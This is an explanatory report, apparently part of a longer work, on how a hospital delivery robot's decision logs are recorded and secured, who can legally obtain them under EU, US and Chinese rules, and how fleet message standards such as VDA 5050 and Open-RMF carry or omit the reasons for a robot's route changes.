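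A short buffer needs far less storage. Ten minutes of uncompressed images from one camera take up about 5.5 GB, and the recorder can overwrite them continuously unless something triggers permanent storage. This also limits the harm to privacy, since the recorder would erase most patients' faces within minutes. The danger is making the buffer too short. The robot chose corridor B almost 32 seconds before it slowed beside the visitor, so a 7-second window, like the one proposed for cars, would include the contact but not the decision that led to it.

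The hospital could therefore keep written decisions for weeks and images for ten minutes, and save the whole buffer after a trigger. If nothing else sets off the trigger, the visitor still has only ten minutes to complain before the images are lost. Staff need to be able to save the recording as soon as she phones or speaks to someone, without first deciding whether her complaint is justified.

Even a log with no images can be sensitive. Delivery times can hint at patients' treatment and show when drugs are travelling through an empty corridor. Stored commands can show how quickly each nurse works, which a manager might be tempted to use in an appraisal. Sound is more sensitive still, because a microphone picks up conversations that have nothing to do with the robot. The draft allows for sound, but a delivery robot has little need to keep it.

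It is better to encrypt the original images and give most people a copy with blurred faces than to keep only the blurred version. Replay requires the originals because the policy acted on unblurred images and may react differently to blurred ones. With public-key encryption, the recorder stores a key that can only lock the data, and someone else holds the key that unlocks them, so a thief who steals the robot can't read the files.

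Encryption protects the files from outsiders but doesn't stop software from feeding the recorder false data. The draft allows the recorder to run as a program alongside the robot's control system, so a virus like the one in the toy dog story could change both the robot's behaviour and the record of it. A separate device with its own connection to the motors and sensors is safer, though it costs more and must also be secured. Investigators also need a connection for retrieving the data, which the hospital should not leave open to the internet.

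The remaining choice is who holds the key that unlocks the log. If only the manufacturer has it, the manufacturer controls evidence that may count against it, and the same is true of the hospital if its staff left the bed in the corridor. The manufacturer and the hospital could each hold half the key, so that neither could read the log alone, but then either could block an investigation. Giving a complete key to an outside body would prevent this. In the UK, that body might be the Health and Safety Executive, which investigates industrial accidents and whose remit, according to Winfield and Studley, arguably covers care robots in hospitals. A robot in a private home has no such investigator, so its owner would need another way to unlock the log.

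## What regulators, owners and injured people can demand

People who don't hold the key to a robot's log may still have a legal right to some of its contents. Suppose the hospital is in an EU country and received its robot in February 2027. A safety inspector, the hospital and the visitor could each ask for records, but under different laws, which cover different data and set different conditions.

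### What a safety authority can obtain

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most powered machines with moving parts, including delivery robots, but excludes cars and most household appliances. It would therefore cover nextVac's hospital cleaner, but probably not a similar cleaner designed for homes.

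Annex III of the regulation lists the safety requirements that a machine has to meet. Section 1.2.1 includes two about records.

| Record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the sale | All machines with such software | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function | Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, designed to work with varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

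Both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with Annex III, and a national authority must give reasons when it asks for the records.

The one-year record applies only to "self-evolving" robots, a term the regulation does not define. A robot that keeps adjusting its own weights as it drives around the hospital clearly qualifies. A bed detector whose weights the manufacturer froze before the sale arguably doesn't, even though nobody can tell how it reaches its results. A robot whose manufacturer retrains it on the whole fleet's data and sends out updates is somewhere in between, because it changes, but not by itself.

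The record also has to concern a safety function, such as stopping for a person. Choosing the quicker of two corridors isn't a safety function, so the log entry "take corridor B, because 0.62 is above the limit of 0.50" probably falls outside the duty. The visitor's question is closer to being covered. If self-evolving software decides when the robot stops for people, the manufacturer must design the robot to record data on those decisions. But if a laser scanner with fixed rules does the stopping, which is easier to test and probably safer, the regulation doesn't require a record of decisions.

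Section 1.2.1 also does not name anyone who must keep the data. It requires manufacturers to design the machine so that recording is possible and the data last a year. In practice, the hospital has the data if they stay on the robot, and the manufacturer has them if they go to a server. A purchase contract should specify who must keep them.

The courts will have to decide how much "exclusively" rules out. The word probably limits only what people can demand under this regulation, so a court could still order the manufacturer to produce the same file under another law. But a manufacturer may well argue that nobody can use the file in a lawsuit.

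An authority can ask for more than these two records. Manufacturers must keep a technical file for ten years after placing the machine on the market. The file includes the source code or programming logic of safety software, which authorities can obtain if they need it to check conformity. For autonomous machines controlled by sensor data, the file also describes, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how the manufacturer developed and tested it. The regulation defines source code as human-readable, so the weights of a neural network probably don't qualify. But under the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, authorities can also demand access to a product's embedded software, and can buy a robot and take it apart.

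Section 1.1.9 helps with a problem that the 2022 draft standard for recorders left open. It requires a machine to be able to identify its installed safety software at all times and to collect evidence of any change to its software or settings. An inspector who arrives the day after the contact in corridor B can then find out which version was running. If the software has been updated by then, she can use the five-year log.

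The regulation also gives operators a limited right to an explanation. Under section 1.1.6, self-evolving machines must, where relevant, communicate their planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". Operators include people who install, run, clean or move a machine, so a nurse who sends the robot on its way probably counts. The visitor doesn't, because under the regulation she is at most an "exposed person". Annex III also provides that where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, manufacturers must come as close to it as they can. A manufacturer could rely on that provision when a robot with a learned policy gives a poor explanation of why it acts.

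### Machinery and the AI omnibus

Until July 2026, a robot that relied on AI for safety was due to come under both EU machinery law and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties apply directly to products covered by the laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which then included machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, moved machinery to Section B, where hardly any of those duties apply and the EU has to put equivalent ones into the product law. The omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July and did not change the recording duties in section 1.2.1.

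The move matters only for high-risk AI. In machinery, this broadly means AI that is a safety component or the machine itself, and that an outside body has to check before sale. Self-evolving safety software based on machine learning is the main example. The AI Act would have required automatic logs for such systems. Manufacturers would have had to keep any logs under their control for at least six months, give buyers instructions for interpreting the logs, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Read literally, the omnibus also exempts these systems from Article 50, the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, although it would still apply to a separate chatbot in the same robot.

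The European Commission must now add requirements to Annex III by delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. The omnibus requires these additions to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, information for buyers, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting incidents (17, 19, 72 and 73). The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

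That list leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to keep the logs they control and to tell workers before using high-risk AI at work. The omission is understandable, since the Machinery Regulation deals with manufacturers and sellers, but nothing in the omnibus makes up for it. Some duties on the list will also be hard to fit into Annex III, which sets requirements for how manufacturers design and build machines. Companies report incidents, for example, after the machine has left the factory.

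Trade unions see the change as a loss. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), both officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. No warning explains the failure, and the driver and the safety representative have no record from which to work out whether the sensors or the training data were to blame. Ståhl and Romani say machinery is now in limbo for two years. They say manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

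The forklift example is stronger than the complaint about delay. If the braking software is self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation will require a record from January 2027, but only an authority can demand it, so the driver and the safety representative would still have no evidence to rely on. The omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for products that stayed in Section A, so the rules for machinery would have been delayed just as long without the move. The unions have instead lost certainty about what the rules will contain. They are also right about standards. A manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI, but until the Commission acts, Annex III contains few such requirements.

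Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The definition in the omnibus covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which surely includes an emergency brake. The hospital robot's route planner is a harder case. A recital excludes systems that serve only automation, convenience or efficiency, but the definition itself also covers any component whose failure endangers people.

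Manufacturers had argued that two laws would make them prove the same thing twice. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in its briefing *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that, in principle, they no longer have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine, including that component, under the Machinery Regulation. This is a reasonable aim, and an inspector may well find one file about a brake easier to use than two. But avoiding duplication doesn't require asking for less information, and EUROGIP cautions that the actual effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A requirement that buyers receive logs they can interpret, as the AI Act would have provided, would be a good sign for the hospital.

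### What the owner can obtain

The hospital can ask for data without suspecting a fault. Under the EU's Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), which has applied since 12 September 2025, the user of a connected product has a right to the data the product generates. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product, so here it is the hospital and not the nurse. The manufacturer must provide the data free of charge, in a machine-readable format, with the information needed to interpret them. Where relevant and technically feasible, it must provide them continuously and in real time.

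For products placed on the market after 12 September 2026, manufacturers must also build in direct access to the data for users, where relevant and feasible. Before the sale, the seller must state what kinds of data the product can generate, how much, where the data will be stored and for how long. A hospital can then check before signing whether the robot overwrites its records after ten minutes or ten days.

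The Data Act covers raw data and data that the manufacturer has processed just enough to make them usable, such as speed, position and distance. According to its recitals, it doesn't cover information that a company infers from these data, particularly with complex proprietary algorithms. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident of its right to the wheel speeds and laser distances from corridor B. Whether the Act covers the detector's output, "bed, 0.62", is debatable. The manufacturer will probably argue that the decision to take corridor B is its software's inference, so the hospital may have no right to learn why the robot was there. The position under section 1.2.1 is almost the opposite, because the authority's one-year record is about decisions.

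The Data Act's sharing duties exempt data from products made by firms with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless the firm is linked to a larger company. Many robot makers are that small, so they may not have to share anything. The act also doesn't oblige anyone to record data or to keep them longer than planned, so a request that arrives after the robot has overwritten the data will produce nothing.

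The hospital can ask the manufacturer to send the data to a third party, such as an independent engineer or a repair firm. In principle, that could be an expert working for the visitor, if the hospital is willing. Camera images are personal data about the people in them, so the hospital needs a legal basis under data-protection law, such as investigating an injury, when it asks for pictures of patients and visitors.

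### What an injured person can obtain

The visitor's strongest right to evidence depends on whether the robot hurt her. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, governs products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states had to write it into national law by the same date. Robots placed on the market earlier remain under a 1985 directive, which has no rules on disclosing evidence.

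Under the new directive, she can claim compensation from the manufacturer for an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, without showing that anyone was careless. She must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. If the robot only startled her, she has no claim and so cannot use the directive to get access to the log.

Suppose she fell and broke her wrist. She would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps a medical report, a witness and the footage from the corridor camera. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It may also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, which would rule out a folder of 60 million costmap values.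 Of the laws here, this one comes closest to giving her an explanation she could use, though she has to go to court for it.

If the manufacturer fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the injured person shows that the robot obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use, or that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals give the example of a missing logging function that the law required. The recording duty in the Machinery Regulation can therefore help her claim, even though it doesn't entitle her to see the record.

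Another presumption applies if, even with the log, she would face excessive difficulties in proving her case, especially because of technical complexity. She then needs to show only that a defect, or its connection to her injury, is likely. Under the recitals, which mention machine learning, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works or why it makes their case harder to prove. This is probably the most helpful rule for someone hurt by a robot with a learned policy, since even engineers with access to every weight may be unable to identify the cause. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the sensors worked and that she stepped backwards into the robot.

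She generally has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. But the record of safety-related decisions has to be kept for only one year. If the robot touched her on 1 March 2027 and she sued in May 2028, the manufacturer could have lawfully deleted the record two months earlier. It would then have no record to disclose, and a court would not presume a defect because of a lawful deletion. She or her lawyer should write to both the manufacturer and the hospital within days and ask them to preserve everything.

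The disclosure rule also discourages detailed records, because a manufacturer that saves every decision with its reason gives claimants more evidence than one that saves the legal minimum. The presumption for excessively difficult cases partly offsets this, since a sparse log can lighten the claimant's burden of proof. Still, a manufacturer's lawyer might reasonably advise it to record less, and only a legal duty to record removes that option.

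Another gap arises if the log is on the hospital's server, because the directive's disclosure rule applies to the defendant, here the manufacturer. The hospital isn't a party to the case, so whether the visitor can get evidence from it depends on national procedure.

### Why data-protection law rarely explains a movement

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, for some automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". People often expect the GDPR to provide a broader right to an explanation of any automated decision.

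On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what explanation people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the person was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

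That is a sensible standard for robots too, and it resembles the contrastive answers a planner can give. But the right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person concerned. The turn into corridor B was a decision about a bed. The visitor's broken wrist is significant, but it resulted from a movement, not from a decision that used her data to judge her. If the sensors missed her, the robot wasn't processing any data about her at that point.

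The ruling would matter for robots that make decisions about individual people. If a care robot identifies a patient, checks his records and refuses to give him a painkiller, he could ask for the logic behind the decision, provided no member of staff had a real say in it. The same might apply to a security robot that recognises faces and turns someone away at a clinic door.

The visitor can still use the ordinary part of Article 15, whether or not she was hurt. The hospital normally has one month to reply and would have to give her a copy of any images in which she can be identified, probably with other people blurred. Those images could show where she stood and how close the robot came, but not how the software interpreted them. They would be gone after ten minutes unless someone had saved them.

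### Trade secrets

A manufacturer that doesn't want to hand over a log is likely to call it a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. The strength of this argument depends on who is asking for the log.

A trade secrecy claim carries least weight with a safety authority, which can get the information but must keep it confidential. Article 49 of the Machinery Regulation does, however, allow disclosure when it is in the public interest. In a product liability case, the judge must consider the manufacturer's legitimate interests and can limit who sees a document or hears it discussed. Under C-203/22, a company in a GDPR case must give the allegedly secret information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National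 law can't automatically rule out access because a trade secret is at stake.

Under the Data Act, the hospital has to negotiate for data that contains trade secrets. The manufacturer can ask for safeguards such as a confidentiality agreement, and can withhold the data if the hospital doesn't agree to them or breaks them. The manufacturer can refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, by showing that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the safeguards, and it has to notify the national authority when it does. In November 2025 the Commission proposed also allowing refusal when the secrets risk leaking to countries that protect them poorly.

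There would be a weak case for keeping most of the hospital's log secret. Competitors may not know the limit of 0.50, but anyone could find it in an afternoon of trials with a bed in a corridor. Wheel speeds reveal even less. The case for keeping a learned policy's weights secret is much stronger, because they took a lot of money to train and a thief could copy them in minutes.

An investigator needs those weights to replay a decision, but they can stay with the manufacturer. The manufacturer could run the model on the saved images on its own computers while an independent engineer chooses the changes, such as erasing the bed, and watches the results. She would need to check that the weights match the hash in the robot's log, because otherwise the manufacturer could show her a better version than the one the robot was running in corridor B. A court could order this arrangement, and a hospital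 could write it into its contract.

### When the maker controls the evidence

Most of the European rights depend on someone making a request. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order in June 2021 that requires companies to report road vehicle crashes without being asked. The order covers vehicles with automated driving, and some with advanced driver assistance, if the system was active within 30 seconds of the crash. At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended this to five days and reduced some of the reporting on driver assistance. The five-day deadline covers any crash in which an automated vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

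NHTSA publishes data from these reports. Companies can ask it to withhold a few entries as confidential business information, including the software version and the written account of what happened, and some companies do so routinely. A reader may then learn that a car hit a cyclist at an intersection but not what the car was trying to do. (The order doesn't apply to hospital robots. US employers must report a worker's death or admission to hospital to the workplace safety agency, but that wouldn't cover a visitor.)

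A duty to report works only if the report is complete. The self-driving taxi in Yang and colleagues' San Francisco example belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a woman and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her, stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had recorded all of this. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At those meetings, staff played a video, intending officials to learn of the dragging by watching it. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Journalists saw a version of the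 video that ended before the taxi started to pull over.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report.

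The recording was good, but Cruise chose which part of it to show regulators and how to describe it, so better recording would not have prevented the problem. A written summary also left out the fact that mattered most for fixing the software, which was that the taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it. According to some accounts, the taxi could hardly have avoided her when she was thrown in front of it, but the software caused it to pull over afterward.

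A European authority that sends a manufacturer a reasoned request could end up in the same position, because it has to specify which records it wants before it knows which ones exist. It would do better to ask for the whole buffer, from the choice of corridor to the robot's arrival at the ward, than for "the incident". If the recorder chains its records with hashes, the authority can also check that nobody has removed records from the middle.

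The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to inform authorities immediately if they have reason to believe that a machine breaks the rules and presents a risk. But manufacturers make that judgment themselves, and are unlikely to conclude this from one light contact with a visitor. The incident reports that the omnibus requires the Commission to include by August 2028 would come closer to the American duty. They still wouldn't cover this case, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires serious harm to health or property, or something comparably serious.

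### China's identification codes

Anyone who wants a robot's records first has to identify the robot. On 6 November 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules that would give every robot a unique code when it leaves the factory. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that the ministry invited comments until 5 December.

The code's four parts cover the manufacturer, the product description, the serial number and "other" information. Manufacturers would have to follow a national standard, GB/T 48541-2026, which was still a draft at the time. Standards of this type are normally voluntary in China, but IT之家 notes that they become binding in practice once official rules cite them.

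The draft extends an existing scheme for humanoids to industrial, service and specialised robots. In May 2026, a committee under the ministry launched a platform that tracks each humanoid from the factory to recycling using a 29-character code. By then, more than 100 companies had joined and over 28,000 humanoids had codes. The planned ethics standard for humanoids would also require unique codes.

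In the EU, manufacturers already have to mark machines with a model name, any serial number and their contact details. If a machine is too small, these must go on the packaging or in an accompanying document. The main difference in China would be that all manufacturers use the same format, which would make it much easier to build a register. With a register, an injured passer-by who had photographed the code on the robot could find the manufacturer even if the robot had driven off, and an authority could see whether robots of the same model had hurt other people.

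The code would not explain any decision. Unless the ministry uses the "other" part for this, the code as reported also doesn't identify the software, which can change many times during a robot's life. The report doesn't mention any right for members of the public to look up a code or obtain a log.

### Who gets the hospital robot's log

Nobody in the hospital has an undisputed legal right to the whole log from corridor B.

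| Who asks | Route | What they can expect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety authority | Reasoned request under the Machinery Regulation | Software versions, and data on decisions to stop if self-evolving software makes them | The choice of corridor is probably not a safety function |
| Hospital | Data Act | Wheel and laser readings, possibly the detection | The manufacturer may call the decision an inference, or be too small for the act to apply |
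| Visitor, if injured | Court order under the Product Liability Directive | Whatever is relevant, in a form she can understand | She has to sue, and the records may be gone |
| Visitor, if not injured | GDPR Article 15 | Images of herself | The robot overwrites them after ten minutes |
| Nurse | The "why" function, or a request to the hospital | Whatever the robot or the hospital tells her | She has no right to the log itself |

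The hospital can avoid most of these obstacles through the purchase contract, since the Data Act doesn't stop a manufacturer from agreeing to share more than the minimum. The contract should entitle the hospital to every recorded decision, with the reason for it and the software version, as well as the sensor readings. It should also let the hospital give the records to an injured person's expert and require the manufacturer to help with replays.

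After the contact, the visitor's quickest way to get the records is still to phone the number on the robot, so that staff save the buffer and the hospital can retrieve the files under the contract. If she was hurt, the hospital and the manufacturer should keep a sealed copy for at least three years, so that it outlasts the usual time limit for her claim. The hospital may hesitate to give her the files, because they could show that its staff had left a bed where the robot needed to pass. She would then have to ask a court for them, and the sealed copy would still be available.

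## Messages between robots from different makers

The delivery robot reports to a fleet manager while it works, so some of the data the hospital would have to request from the manufacturer already crosses the hospital's network. If the messages follow a published format, the hospital can read and store them without the manufacturer's help. IEEE 7001 doesn't cover transparency between machines, so the formats come mainly from industry groups. These groups want robots from different makers to share a building without blocking each other, and a fleet manager needs less information for that than a person needs to understand a decision.

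### From status to instruction

J3216, a standard from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE, sorts messages between cooperating road vehicles into four classes. Connected Automated Driving's *CDA cooperation classes* lists the classes from the 2021 edition, and they suit robots in a building just as well.

| Class | What a machine sends | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| A, status-sharing | Its present state, or something it has sensed | The robot's position, or a bed in corridor A |
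| B, intent-sharing | What it plans to do | The planned path through corridor B |
| C, agreement-seeking | A plan that others can accept or refuse | A proposal that a linen robot wait while the delivery robot passes |
| D, prescriptive | An instruction for the recipient to follow | An order to stay out of corridor A |

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) gives a coordinated merge as an example of seeking agreement. The classes can also work together, as in the merge described in SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024), where roadside equipment issues instructions while the merging vehicles exchange status or agreement messages.

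Status messages can describe people as well as machines. Connected Automated Driving's *Status-sharing cooperation* gives the example of a roadside device that reports a pedestrian approaching a crosswalk. A nearby automated vehicle may use the report alongside its own sensor data. A camera in corridor B could similarly report the visitor to the delivery robot, which would help if the robot's sensors had missed her.

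None of the four message classes is meant for giving reasons, so a robot can share its position, path and proposals without ever explaining why something changed.

### Orders and states in VDA 5050

VDA 5050 is a voluntary message format for robots that transport goods. The German industry associations for carmakers (VDA) and machinery makers (VDMA) publish it. The current release is version 3.0.0, according to *What is the VDA 5050?* from KIT, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the format's technical development. VDA (2026) announced this version in April as the first to account for robots that plan their own paths.

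VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) sets out how the fleet manager and the robots exchange messages. Each message is a short text made up of named fields. It goes through a broker, a program that passes it to every system subscribed to its topic.

The fleet manager starts by sending an order, which describes a route as places ("nodes") and connections between them ("edges"). It releases the first part of the route and leaves the rest provisional. The robot must stop at the end of the released part unless the fleet manager releases more. Because a wireless network can lose messages, the fleet manager can't change a part it has already released. It can only try to cancel the order and send a new one.

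The robot answers with state messages at least every 30 seconds, and also after certain events, such as a new error or when it starts or stops driving. These are the main contents.

| Subject | What the state message contains |
|---|---|
| Progress | The current order, the last node reached, and the nodes and edges still ahead |
| Movement | Position, speed, and the planned path if the robot plans its own |
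| Control | The operating mode, such as automatic or manual |
| Load and power | What the robot is carrying and how much charge is left |
| Requests | Requests to enter a controlled zone or to leave a prescribed path |
| Errors | A type, a level, references to the order or place concerned, and explanatory text |
| Safety state | Whether an emergency stop is active, and whether something has entered the protective field |
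| Information | Anything else, for display and debugging only |

Errors have four levels. After a "warning" or an "urgent" error, the robot can continue its order. After a "critical" error, it can't continue but can accept a new order. A "fatal" error, such as losing track of its position, requires a person to step in.

Under VDA 5050, a robot needs permission to enter some zones. It sends a request, and the fleet manager grants, queues or rejects it. A grant can have an expiry time, and the fleet manager can revoke it. If no answer arrives in time, the robot has to stay out. This is the closest the standard comes to a process for reaching agreement, although the fleet manager always makes the final decision.

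### The message from the junction

In VDA 5050, the way the order is written determines whether the robot or the fleet manager chooses corridor B. If the order includes a node halfway down corridor A, the robot reports a critical error saying that the node is unreachable, then waits for the fleet manager to pick a new route. An investigator trying to learn why the robot was in corridor B would need the fleet manager's records as well as the robot's.

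If the order names only the junction and the ward, a robot that plans its own path can make the switch itself. Its next state message would include these fields, shown here with invented values.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 14:02:10.4 |
| orderId | medication-118 |
| lastNodeId | junction |
| nodeStates | ward |
| plannedPath | A curve through corridor B to the ward |
| operatingMode | AUTOMATIC |
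| errors | None |
| safetyState | No emergency stop, protective field clear |

The fleet manager can compare this message with the previous one and work out that the route has changed. The message does not include the bed, the confidence of 0.62 or the rule that triggered a detour based on them.

Even the new route may arrive late. VDA's list of events that trigger a state message does not include a change of planned path, so a robot could send the new path up to 30 seconds later, after driving 30 m at 1 m/s. But the specification also says the path should be updated after any significant change, and a careful manufacturer would send the message at once.

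The state message has no standard field for evidence about an obstacle or for the confidence of a detection. It has a score from 0 to 1 for how well the robot has located itself, but only for logging and display. A manufacturer that wanted to send more could put "bed in corridor A, 0.62" in the information field. Staff could read it on a screen, but VDA doesn't allow the fleet manager to base decisions on that field. The manufacturer could instead define its own error type, such as "corridor blocked", and attach the confidence as a reference. A new error triggers a message immediately, which also solves the problem of delay. But another maker's fleet manager would have no agreed meaning for the error without a shared vocabulary, and a sensible detour would count as a fault.

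The missing number matters when robots report different things. Suppose a linen robot from another maker passes the junction a minute later, and its detector puts the probability of a blockage at 0.2. If both detectors are well calibrated, their errors are independent, and the corridor was equally likely to be blocked or clear to begin with, the fleet manager can combine the two figures:

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ / [*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)] = 0.124 / (0.124 + 0.304) ≈ 0.29.

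A robot that compares expected distances should take the detour only if the probability that corridor A is blocked exceeds about 0.385, so the next robot should take corridor A. If the messages contained only "blocked" or "clear", the fleet manager would have one of each and could do little better than believe the more recent one.

VDA could add an optional obstacle report without breaking existing systems. It accepts proposals from anyone through its public code repository and treats a new optional field as a minor update. A report with a location, a label, a confidence level and an expiry time would be enough to describe the bed.

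### A shared schedule in Open-RMF

Open-RMF is open-source software for buildings where several robot fleets each keep their own fleet manager. The Open Source Robotics Foundation's *RMF Core Overview* describes a shared schedule of all the robots' planned routes. Each fleet has an adapter, a program that translates between its fleet manager and Open-RMF.

Suppose the linen robot is coming through corridor B towards the junction. Both fleets have posted their robots' itineraries to the schedule. When the delivery robot switches to corridor B, its adapter posts a new itinerary, and the schedule detects a conflict. According to OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system integrator sets two radii for each robot, one for its physical footprint and a larger one for the area that other vehicles should keep clear of. A conflict means that one robot's footprint would enter the other's clear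 area.

The schedule then notifies both fleet managers, which start to negotiate. Each submits its preferred itinerary and responds to the other's with an itinerary that would accommodate it. A separate program, the "judge", chooses among the proposals and notifies the fleet managers of the result.

The standard judge treats all robots as equal and picks the solution with the least total delay. If the delivery robot carrying medication would lose 25 seconds by waiting at the junction, and the linen robot would lose 40 seconds by backing out of the corridor, the judge makes the delivery robot wait. If the hospital counted each second of medication delay as two seconds of linen delay, the delivery robot's wait would count as 50 seconds against the linen robot's 40, and the delivery robot would go first. Integrators can replace the judge with one that applies such a rule, so a hospital should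 ask which rule its judge uses.

Proposals rejected during negotiation are also useful for answering contrastive questions, because they are the alternatives to the chosen plan. If the hospital stores them, a nurse can learn that her delivery waited 25 seconds because the alternative would have delayed the linen by 40 seconds. ROS's *rmf_traffic_msgs* has separate message types for itineraries, delays, conflict notices, proposals, rejections and conclusions, so a recorder could save each step. However, the schedule is a database of intended movements, so it would show that the delivery robot changed its route but, again, not the bed that caused the change.

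Open-RMF also shows that robots need more than shared information to avoid blocking each other. OSRF distinguishes four levels of access to a fleet. With "full control", Open-RMF can set each robot's path. With "traffic light" control, it can only pause and resume robots, and with "read only" access, it receives their status but can't influence them. At the fourth level, the fleet has no connection to Open-RMF, and OSRF considers it incompatible. A shared space can have at most one read-only fleet, because two fleets that report their positions but never give way are likely to get stuck.

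A parked robot can block others. *OpenRMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large Scale Robot Fleets*, from the 2024 ROSCon developers' conference, describes robots waiting to recharge while another robot occupies the space, and proposes a reservation system.

Published trials that count how often robots from different makers block each other are hard to find. The hospital could run its own trial before buying, by putting a bed in corridor A 100 times while both makers' robots are working. Even if no robots got stuck, the true rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, so the trial would catch only fairly common problems.

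### MassRobotics, ISO and China

MassRobotics, a robotics hub in Boston, published a standard in May 2021 that requires much less than VDA 5050. Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots* reports that the initial version had only two messages, one for setup and one for status, including the robot's future destination. StandICT.eu's *MassRobotics Interoperability Standard* describes the aim as sharing status and "rules of the road" so that different makers' robots can coexist. In SAE's terms, the two messages cover status and a little intent. A fleet that offered only these messages would be roughly comparable to Open-RMF's read-only fleets.

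ISO 21423, a draft ISO standard for industrial mobile robots, has a wider scope, covering communication among different vendors' robots, their fleet managers and other company systems. It excludes safety requirements and machines on public roads. *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists July 2023 as the start of the work, July 2025 for a draft and May 2026 for a final draft. ISO members normally vote on a final draft without reopening its technical content, so the May text should be close to what buyers will use. Whether a hospital counts as an "industrial environment" is debatable, but a purchase contract can cite the standard anyway.

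In June 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited comments on a list of proposed standards, one of which would set general technical requirements for systems that interconnect humanoid robots, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (周, 2026). The ministry was only proposing to write this standard, and its announcement gave just the title. A Hong Kong news item by 黃 adds that the standard would cover data exchange and cooperative control between devices, but the page carries a notice about AI-generated content, so that detail needs confirmation. In August the ministry announced a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with comments open until 23 September, according to Xinhua's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (周, 2026). Humanoid makers could therefore get a common message format within a few years, but it is too early to know whether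 messages in that format will be able to include the reasons for a robot's decisions.

### What a common format discloses

Common formats can make independent monitoring easier. With VDA 5050, the hospital can subscribe to the state messages of every robot in the building and store them on its own computer. The record would show where each robot was, what path it planned, and whether it was in automatic mode or under a person's control. Because the hospital would hold this record, a manufacturer could not later choose which part to show. If the visitor pressed the robot's bumper in corridor B, the change in the safety state would trigger a message, which the hospital could use as a signal to save the robot's image buffer.

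This record could omit the robot's contact with the visitor. VDA 5050 sends state messages on a best-effort basis, so the message reporting the contact could get lost. Messages are numbered in sequence, so a jump from 4127 to 4129 would show that one was missing, but not what it contained. If the robot's sensors never registered the visitor, the robot would not report the contact at all.

The hospital could also match the messages to the software that produced them. In VDA 5050, each robot provides a "factsheet" about its model, which can include its software and hardware versions. The hospital would have to request a new factsheet after every update and keep the old ones.

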